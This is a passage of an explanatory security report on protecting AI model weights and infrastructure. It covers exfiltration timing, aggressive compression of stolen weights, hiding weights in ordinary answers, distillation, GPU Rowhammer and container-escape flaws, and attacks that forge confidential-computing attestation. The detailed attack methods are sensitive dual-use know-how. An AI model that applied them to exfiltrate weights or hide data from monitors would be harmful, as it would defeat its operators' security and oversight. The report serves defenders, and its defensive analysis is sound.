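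If the accusation is correct, one person with little preparation could damage infrastructure that several data centres rely on. RAND gave amateurs the lowest score for an armed break-in, but that score was for stealing weights. A thief has to get inside and leave with the weights, while a saboteur may only need to reach an electrical transformer.

It is hard to say how many people might try to attack a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes leaked police and intelligence assessments that warn of such attacks. A civil rights lawyer quoted in the article objects that these kinds of assessments treat protest and strong opinions as signs of coming violence, and are often based on vague reports of innocent behaviour. Owners would learn more from studying actual attacks, which have been rare outside war zones, and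 from asking the power company how quickly it could replace a transformer.

A company can do little by itself to deter a foreign government from sending drones. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. In the ranking by importance, a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, ahead of any technical measure. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but those companies can't sell a national deterrence policy.

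### How long it takes to copy a model out

A thief who has gained access to the weights still has to get them out of the building. If he sends them over the network, the transfer time is the size of the model divided by the speed of the connection.

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, which is slow for a data centre, and 11.6 days at one megabyte per second.

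RAND and others recommend egress limits because the operator has a far better chance of catching a thief in 11 days than in 13 minutes. Guo and Tomlinson mention speed-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centres. Egress limits are attractive because they don't depend on recognising the thief. Even if he has stolen an administrator's password or found an unknown flaw in the software, the terabyte still has to pass through the same narrow connection.

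The limit has to apply to the facility's total outbound traffic. If an operator instead limits each of 1,000 servers to one megabyte per second, a thief who controls all of them can send a different piece of the model from each and finish in under 17 minutes. A device outside the servers should also enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a server's firmware could switch off a limit that runs on that server.

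### Making the stolen copy smaller

A thief can get more through the same connection by compressing the model first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a thief could compress it. Companies usually compress models by a factor of two to four to make them run faster, but the result has to work immediately. A thief can compress further because he can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later on his own machines.

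Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups and clustered similar groups. They replaced each group with a reference to a typical example from its cluster, then repeated the process on the remaining errors. To repair the model, they reconstructed approximate weights and briefly trained it again. The repair of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer had used to train it. The repair of the larger Qwen2-7B used only 50 million.

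The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The originals use 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
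| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% |

Random weights given the same repair training scored only 25.6% and 27.4%, so the abilities came from the compressed weights, not the repair. At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points, whereas a leading conventional method produced a model that did no better than guessing.

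Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Their claim of "minimal trade-offs" for compression of 16 to 100 times seems too strong. The 7-billion-weight model lost 22 points when compressed about 10 times, possibly because it had so little repair training. Even the smaller model got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

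Brown and colleagues achieved the highest compression with Llama-3-70B, which they reduced to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160 times smaller. The reconstructed weights were close to the originals, but nobody fully tested how well the model worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress, so a leading model might compress better than these small ones. These results are a reason to worry about compression of 100 times, but they don't yet show that a thief would end up with a useful model.

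### Hiding a model in ordinary answers

The attack that Brown and colleagues have in mind is slower and stealthier than sending a large file. They assume the attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't walk in and copy them to a disk. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker must hide pieces of the model inside normal-looking answers and send them to accounts he controls. The time this takes, in days, is:

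T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives in a day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

For a model like GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, compressed 32 times. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of a service with 100 million daily users, and suppose that he can use up to a tenth of each answer. Putting those upper limits into the formula gives:

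| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. In the text-only case, the attacker would then have about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83% chance with it.

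These times rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. Compressing the model 32 times leaves half a bit per weight, slightly beyond the point where the smaller Qwen model lost 8 points. Running 200,000 fake accounts would itself be a large operation. With 2,000 accounts, every time in the table would be 100 times longer, and a compressed theft through text and images would take about a year. The least realistic assumption is that the chance of detection stays the same however much data the attacker takes each day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. An attacker sending a whole model through video in seven minutes would surely be easier to notice than one taking six months.

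The comparison between rows is more reliable than the times themselves. Adding one image a day to ten pages of text makes the theft 51 times faster, which is a larger effect than that of the assumed compression.

### What an egress limit costs

Compressed weights take less time to send out, so a defender needs a lower limit on outbound data for the same protection. If a developer wants the theft of a trillion-weight model to take at least 30 days, the service can send its customers only as much data in that time as the stolen copy contains. If each token takes up four bytes and a million tokens sell for $25, the limit also caps what the service can earn from its answers.

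| Bits per weight in the stolen copy | Size | Time to copy at 1 MB/s | Limit for a 30-day theft | Most the service can sell in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 386 kB/s | $6.3 million |
| 2.03 | 254 GB | 2.9 days | 98 kB/s | $1.6 million |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 40 hours | 55 kB/s | $900,000 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 24 kB/s | $390,000 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 4.8 kB/s | $78,000 |

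Even $6.3 million a month is far too little for a company that spent billions developing the model. At ten pages a day per user, as in the earlier example, the highest limit in the table would support about 1.1 million users, and a limit based on 1.15 bits per weight would support 160,000. At one image a day per user, the highest limit would support only 22,000 people, and at half an hour of video a day it would support 29.

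The developer can recover some of this by compressing the model's answers, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed. If text shrinks to a quarter of its size, the service can sell four times as much under the same limit. The developer can also keep the language model separate from the systems that produce images and speech, as Brown and colleagues recommend. The language model sends a short written description to another server, which makes the picture. The image server needs a fast connection to the outside, but it doesn't have the language model's weights.

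Inspecting the traffic also helps. The table assumes that a thief can use the whole connection. If inspection forces him to hide the weights in a tenth of each answer, the developer can raise the limit tenfold for the same protection. The higher limit would allow as much as $63 million in sales if the thief needs an 8-bit copy, but only $9 million if he can compress it to 1.15 bits per weight. Both figures are still small for a popular service, and they depend on the inspection working.

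A strict limit is therefore much more practical where a developer trains a model than where it serves one to the public. Training produces little that outsiders need to receive, and staff can move finished models on encrypted disks. At a site that serves the public, a looser limit is still worthwhile because it stops a thief from taking everything in 13 minutes, but the developer also needs other ways to catch the thief. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes similar guidance on training and testing AI agents, which NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance recommends letting systems contact only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway.

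Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights. In one, they trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made the stolen copy only 3–10% larger, so a theft that would have taken 40 hours would take at most 44.

Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a model and got it working again after a few dozen training steps, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

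They preferred the remaining option, a hidden mark recording where and when each copy was made. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, though, and a thief repairing a compressed model might train it on a billion tokens. The mark is still quick enough to add that it is worth using. But it can only identify a stolen model if somebody finds it, and an intelligence service would have no reason to let anyone see its copy.

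### Distillation

In distillation, a cheaper alternative to stealing a model's weights, a rival asks the model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The attacker needs no flaw in the data centre's defences because the gateway is supposed to answer questions. Guo and Tomlinson list distillation among the attacks that operators should try to detect, and cite cases flagged by Anthropic, but do not give the scale of those cases.

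Egress limits don't stop the rival from collecting the model's answers. For example, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes, and cost $25,000 at $25 per million tokens. That is 0.4% of the 1,000 gigabytes a month allowed by the highest limit in the table, and even the lowest limit would let all the answers through. If the rival spread the questions over 1,000 accounts for 30 days, each account would send about 33 a day, no more than an enthusiastic customer might.

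The operator has to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as hundreds of new customers asking systematic questions about the same subject. That requires the logs Guo and Tomlinson recommend and some tolerance for mistakes, because a company testing the model before buying it might behave similarly. Limiting how much each account can ask makes distillation slower and more expensive, but annoys the customers who spend the most.

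Distillation usually gives the rival less than theft would. Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to perform significantly worse than the originals. The rival also needs its own model to start from and the computing power to train it, and it learns only from the answers to the questions it asks. But $25,000 is much less than the budget for an OC3 or OC4 operation, and distillation doesn't require a break-in. The operator can close the accounts when it discovers them, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

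## Securing AI workloads on rented cloud clusters

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust dilemma between users, the model owner and the operator. On a rented cluster, this dilemma involves six risks, because each party could harm either of the other two.

| Who is at risk | From whom | What could go wrong | What helps prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Model owner | Keeps the user's prompts, trains on them or loses them to a thief | Contract terms on storage and deletion; data protection law |
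| User | Operator | Staff read prompts in memory or logs | Contract; restricted staff access; trusted execution environments |
| Model owner | User | Distils the model or uses it for crime | Terms of service; limits on each account; logs |
| Model owner | Operator | Staff copy the weights | Contract; encrypted storage; trusted execution environments |
| Operator | Model owner | Runs code that attacks the host or other tenants | Isolation between tenants; monitoring |
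| Operator | User | Sends requests that overload the service or trick an AI agent into attacking it | Request limits; isolated workspaces for agents |

A contract gives the cloud operator a reason to behave, but it can't stop a dishonest employee, and the compensation may be small. Renting a server with eight H100s at the neocloud price of $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $192,000 a year. If the contract caps the operator's liability at a year's fees, as is common, a company that loses a model worth $5 million will recover less than 4% of its value.

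A business can remove some of these risks by taking on two of the roles. If it runs an open-weight model on rented machines for its own staff, it is both the user and the model owner, so it only has to worry about the operator.

The operator's other customers are also a risk. Tenants who share a machine have no contract with one another and usually don't know who the others are, so they depend entirely on the barriers the operator puts between them.

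### Ways to share the hardware

A tenant can rent a whole machine, a virtual machine, a container or a fraction of a GPU. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the real hardware. A container packages a program with the files it needs but uses the host's operating system, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine.

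The table shows what each option would cost for a small model that needs a quarter of an H100 for 30 days, assuming providers charge $2.74 per GPU-hour and proportionally less for part of a GPU.

| What the tenant rents | What separates tenants | Cost for 30 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine with eight GPUs | Separate hardware | $15,800 | Shared networks; firmware that an earlier tenant altered |
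| Virtual machine with one GPU | The hypervisor | $2,000 | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| Container with one GPU | The host's operating system | $2,000 | One flaw can expose the whole host |
| A quarter of a GPU | The GPU's driver or its built-in partitions | $500 | Tenants' data may share the same memory chips |

A tenant that needs only a quarter of a GPU pays 32 times as much if it rents a whole eight-GPU machine to isolate its workload, because it also pays for the capacity it doesn't use. A tenant whose model needs all eight GPUs gets the same isolation at no extra cost. The tenants with the weakest isolation are therefore likely to be small companies with small models, even if their data is very sensitive.

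Providers also have different ways of sharing a GPU among tenants. With time-slicing, tenants take turns on the whole chip. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets their programs run at the same time. Providers can instead divide some server GPUs into partitions with separate sections of memory, which gives stronger isolation but less flexibility. A tenant should ask which method the provider uses, because "a quarter of a GPU" could mean any of these.

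### Leftover data and container escapes

A GPU can expose one program's data to the next if its memory isn't cleared in between. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. An attacker who could run code on the same GPU could read what another user's program had left in a small working memory, and Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Manufacturers issued fixes for some devices. Nvidia's GPUs did not have the flaw, but the case shows why NIST's advice to supercomputer sites about clearing GPUs between users also suits cloud operators.

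Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a container escape flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI services use to connect containers to GPUs. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges, and the helper accepted settings from the container. A customer could use those settings to make the helper load their own code, gaining root on the host and access to the data and models of every other tenant there.

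The attacker only needed a host that had a vulnerable version of the toolkit and would run his container. The host didn't have to be reachable from the internet. Wiz, which sells cloud security software, reported the flaw through a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. To fix the flaw, operators could upgrade to version 1.17.8 or, if they couldn't do so immediately, switch off the helper. In MITRE's public record of the flaw, an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation, but it is dated 18 July, only three days after the bulletin, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

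Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had used other container escapes to reach customer data at the cloud companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. Operators should therefore expect more such flaws. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine around each customer's containers. An attacker who escapes from a container is then still confined to a virtual machine that holds only their own work.

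### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Attackers can also exploit the physics of memory chips, which store each bit as a small electrical charge in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the next row until some of its bits flip. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets attackers change data they have no permission to access. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

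In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They flipped eight bits across four sections of its memory, and a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by:

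2¹⁶ = 65,536

A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which swamps the other weights in the calculation.

This attack required the attacker and the victim to share a GPU with error correction (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. Switching it on stopped the attack, but it can slow these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default.

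GPUBreach also gave the attacker much more control. It targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. An attacker who flipped a bit in his own program's entry could take control of the tables and access all of the GPU's memory. GPUBreach used this access to copy cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs, and then gained root on the host.

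Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes attacks by two teams that took over the host only if its IOMMU was off, which is the default in the machine's startup settings. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Another team's attack, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on because it corrupted data that the GPU was allowed to change and that Nvidia's driver trusted.

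These attacks all needed ECC to be off, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works even with it on. Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects rows read too often, and earlier attacks evaded it by reading decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates its reads on the rows next to the target and times its decoy reads for when the defence is active. On the A6000 with ECC off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

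With that many flips, some fall so close together that ECC can't correct them. On these cards, ECC probably repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two, but three can make it change the wrong bit without reporting an error. Tests on four card models produced 387 double flips and two triple flips.

With ECC on, hammering an A6000 caused about one error an hour that ECC couldn't repair. Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the card is out of service about 23% of the time. The card reports a fault that qualifies it for replacement after nine such errors in the same section of memory, which took less than 18 hours to cause. A malicious tenant could therefore get an operator's card marked as defective by renting it for a day.

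With ECC on, the researchers needed four days to find suitable bits, then took over the host in under two minutes. They had the machine to themselves, so renting each customer a whole machine doesn't protect the operator. Attacks using double flips required the IOMMU to be off, but the much rarer triple flips worked with it on.

The A6000 is a workstation card. The researchers also tested cards with HBM, the type of memory in the H100 and most other large AI accelerators, and saw no flips. GPUThor is therefore a more immediate problem for companies that rent out cheaper cards than for those that run the largest models, although HBM could be vulnerable to a different pattern.

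Nvidia responded in August 2026 by advising operators to switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share GPUs, according to a summary for members of OSG (2026), a network for sharing research computing. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the exploit code was due to become public on 15 November, so operators of vulnerable cards should assume attackers no longer need to develop their own.

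### Open schedulers and the ShadowRay campaigns

Security researchers found all of these isolation failures. Criminals have more often used the account and management layer, where a stolen key or an open control panel can give them the same computing power with far less work. The LLMjackers, for example, ran up other people's bills without having to break isolation.

Ray, an open-source program that many companies use to spread AI work over a cluster, can let attackers in without a stolen key because it accepts jobs through an interface that doesn't require a password. Ray's maintainers say this is deliberate, because the program is only meant for strictly controlled networks. But many users have connected it to the internet, where anyone who finds it can run code on the cluster.

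The security company Oligo reported the first attacks of this kind, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024. Intruders had installed cryptocurrency miners and stolen secrets and data from running AI jobs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which may have started in September 2024. These attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to send their miner to every machine in a cluster. They also looked for Amazon credentials, which could have let them into the rest of a victim's cloud account.

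The attackers limited their mining programs to about 60% of a machine's processing power to avoid attracting attention. This can yield more computing overall, since a thief who takes 60% for a week gets 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 times as much as one who takes everything and is caught after a day. The attackers also gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes and hid their GPU use from Ray. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory was in use.

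Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some are decoys set up by researchers, and attackers can't necessarily use the rest. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks. But the campaign was real, and on 5 November 2025 GitLab removed the account the attackers used to distribute their software. By 10 November, the attackers were operating from GitHub.

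Ray's developers don't consider the password problem a bug, so there is no patch for owners to install. The fix is to keep Ray on a private network and check from outside that network that nobody can reach it.

### Controls for the account

For most tenants, short-lived credentials are the best place to start. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. One LLMjacking victim lost $10,000 an hour, and at that rate 30 minutes of use would cost $5,000.

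Short-lived keys don't help if an intruder stays on a machine that keeps receiving new ones, so each key's permissions matter too. A training job needs to read its data and save its results, but it rarely needs to create new machines or read the company's other files. With narrow permissions, an intruder who takes over the job can't use its key to rent hundreds more GPUs.

Spending and quota caps come next because they limit losses even when the thief has a valid key. Suppose a company normally uses eight H100s and sets a quota of 16. A thief can add only eight more, which cost $526 a day at $2.74 an hour each. If he could start 80, they would cost $5,261 a day. Limits on the number of machines are more reliable than limits on spending, because billing records can arrive hours late and some budget tools only send a warning. A cap can also block legitimate work during a busy week, so somebody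 has to be available to raise it.

Private networks are third on this list only because many stolen keys work through the provider's public login service. For a company that runs Ray, or a model server without a password, a private network should come first. It would have kept the ShadowRay attackers out, since they found their victims by scanning the internet.

Usage alarms can shorten a break-in but can't prevent one. If a thief starts 80 H100s on a Friday evening and an alarm prompts somebody to shut them down within an hour, the bill is at most $219, compared with $10,960 after 50 hours. The usage measurements should come from the provider or the hardware, because an intruder may control the cluster's own dashboard. The alarm also has to reach somebody who is awake and has permission to shut the machines down.

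### Large clouds, GPU-rental firms and marketplaces

Large cloud providers have more security staff than small GPU-rental firms and sometimes hear about vulnerabilities earlier. The GPUThor team told Google, Microsoft and Amazon about its attack before publication, while a small firm may have learned of it from Nvidia's public notice. The researchers rented several of their cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers switch on ECC.

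Large providers can also have isolation flaws. Wiz lists earlier research on Microsoft's Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud, as well as smaller AI companies. These findings come from outside researchers, which makes them more useful than a provider's own description of its security, but they don't amount to a ranking because researchers examine some companies more closely than others. A provider with no published flaws may have had less scrutiny. SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings compare GPU clouds more systematically and include security among their criteria.

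Price is a poor guide to security, but a tenant can work out how much extra security would justify a higher price. At Amazon's rate of $5.97 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs about $18,600 more over 30 days than at the neocloud price. If a break-in would cost the tenant $5 million, Amazon would have to reduce the chance of one by about 0.37 percentage points a month for security alone to justify the difference. A tenant with only public models and data would probably do better with the cheaper provider.

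On a marketplace, the operator may be a stranger renting out his own computer. He physically possesses the machine and usually has full control of its operating system, so he can read anything the tenant puts on it. A marketplace can remove owners who get caught, but a tenant is unlikely to find out that somebody copied a file. These machines are suitable for running public models on data the tenant wouldn't mind publishing, but not for holding private weights, customer records or a key to the company's main cloud account.

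Before signing with any type of provider, a tenant should find out details such as whether each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and how long the provider took to fix NVIDIAScape. A security certificate may not cover any of these.

### Scrambling weights in GPU memory with CloakLM

Encrypting a model on disk doesn't protect it while it is running, because the GPU has to read the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a software defence for a model owner who trusts the server running the model but not the hardware around it. The attacker might control another machine in the data centre, use another GPU on the same internal network, or attach a device that records traffic between the server's processor and its GPU.

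Such an attacker gets raw data without labels showing which weights belong where. This is normally a minor obstacle, because AI software stores weights in long, continuous blocks and loads the layers in order. CloakLM makes that order harder to recover by loading the layers in a random sequence and scattering their contents across the GPU's memory in two-megabyte pages. It also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy the memory through it.

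In tests on Nvidia L40S GPUs, CloakLM reduced the share of memory in continuous blocks from 91–96% to under 3%. Jain and colleagues could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers once a model was running. Rearranging the memory took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and doing it once every 1,500 processing steps had little effect on performance. CloakLM added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, the delay would be about 19 minutes for a trillion weights, though servers loading different parts of the model at once might reduce it.

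The reconstruction test may make CloakLM look stronger than it is. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders, far too many to try. But the weights are still readable, and a better attacker would look for clues in them. If a company had trained its model from a public one, each scrambled page might closely resemble a page of the public model. Jain and colleagues gave their attacker the model's design and a correct answer to check against, but they didn't test this kind of matching.

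The test of recorded traffic was also limited, because Jain and colleagues simulated the recording device in software and tried to reconstruct a small image classifier rather than a language model. Shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between its two categories.

CloakLM's main limitation for a tenant is that it trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware. An operator who controls any of these can find the pages and put them back in order, so CloakLM is better suited to protecting weights from other tenants and people tampering with cables than from the company that runs the server. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible. CloakLM takes only about 300 lines of code and has almost no effect on speed, so it may be worth using for that purpose, but it gives model owners little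 reason to trust an operator they would otherwise avoid.

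## Hiding a model from the operator of the machine it runs on

CloakLM can't hide weights from an operator who controls the host's software. Confidential computing is meant to hide them from such an operator, using encryption built into the processor.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this approach as a separation of roles. A cloud provider runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The model's owner then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator.

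### From the owner's key to someone else's GPU

Confidential computing starts with memory encryption. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The encryption key stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only scrambled data.

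The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects individual programs. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so the owner can run ordinary software in it without changes. Nvidia's H100 and later data centre GPUs can join the protected area. They block outside access to their memory and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor.

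Attestation is supposed to prove to the model's owner that the remote machine is protected. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. If the operator has added a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint will be different.

The owner keeps the decryption key for the weights on its own server, which releases the key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches software the owner has approved. The table shows what happens to the weights at each step.

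| Step | What happens | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner encrypts the weights and uploads them | Its own staff and key server |
| 2 | The operator starts a protected virtual machine | The processor's design; firmware, some of which the operator may supply |
| 3 | The processor and GPU sign reports about themselves | The secrecy of the signing keys |
| 4 | The key server checks the reports and sends the decryption key | Whoever approved the software; any outside service that helps check the reports |
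| 5 | The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU | Nvidia's isolation of the GPU and its encrypted links |
| 6 | The model answers requests | The software serving the model, which can read the weights |

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. If a malicious prompt can make the serving program run an attacker's code, that code runs inside the protected area with the weights. The operator can still switch the machine off, and users can still distil the model from its answers.

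### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares the two modes on a single H100 rented from Google.

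| Hardware and work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| B200, answering requests, well configured | 1–3% |
| B200, answering requests, poorly configured | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| H100, answering requests with a 7-billion-weight model | 15% |
| H100, answering requests with a 30-billion-weight model | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues give the last two figures as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the lost output by the protected machine's output. Dividing by the unprotected machine's output gives the drop a customer would notice. Users also waited 22% longer for the smaller model's first token and 28% longer for the larger one's.

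Configuration matters so much because the processor directs the GPU with many small commands and has to encrypt each one. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it. In a test with about 181 commands per step, sending them separately made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links, and bundling commands doesn't reduce that traffic.

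Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if people think the protection causes little slowdown. They measured its effect on speed but didn't test whether it worked. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, didn't investigate what caused the slowdown they measured, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from newer hardware and how much from tuning.

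The cost is modest for a valuable model. With the larger H100 slowdown, an owner needs 21% more GPUs to serve the same customers. On an eight-H100 server that rents for $192,000 a year, this adds about $40,600 a year. If a theft would cost the owner $5 million, the protection is worth its cost if it cuts the annual chance of theft by at least 0.8 percentage points. With a 3% slowdown, a cut of 0.12 points would be enough.

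### Three cheap attacks on encrypted memory

Data travels between a server's processor and its separate memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Someone who can open the server can insert a device called an interposer to watch or change the traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* in 2020, but the equipment cost around $170,000. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three much cheaper attacks.

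| Attack | Design | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects traffic on older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; made AMD hardware vouch for a tampered virtual machine |
| WireTap | Watches traffic on DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Watches traffic on newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and forged TDX reports; extracted signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

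Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so one program's encrypted data appears where another program can use it. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that the processor decrypts the data anyway because it doesn't check whether someone has moved it.

WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that WireTap only monitors the traffic, and the same is true of TEE.fail. The move to DDR5 mattered because the processors that use it include those that protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those processors.

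### Why encrypted memory leaks

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the memory bus sees two encrypted patterns. Once they work out which is which, they can read every later answer without the encryption key.

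This trick works on attestation keys because the signing calculation repeatedly looks up values in a small table. If the calculation uses a 256-bit key four bits at a time, each lookup selects one of 16 values. An observer who recognises all 64 lookups knows the whole key, whereas guessing the key could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) recovered a key by watching the processor sign a single report. The trick wouldn't work well on model weights, because a block of memory holding several weights has far too many possible values to list.

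Manufacturers chose deterministic encryption to save time and space. The version of SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently on every write but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte at full speed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix existing processors with an update.

### How one stolen key fools every verifier

Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so extracting one doesn't reveal the others. But the owner's remote key server receives only a signature and a certificate showing that it came from some genuine Intel processor. An attacker could therefore buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for a different computer that has no protection.

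Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX report whose contents were obvious nonsense, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A model owner who received a more plausible forgery would send the decryption key, and the attacker could then decrypt the weights without reading anyone's protected memory.

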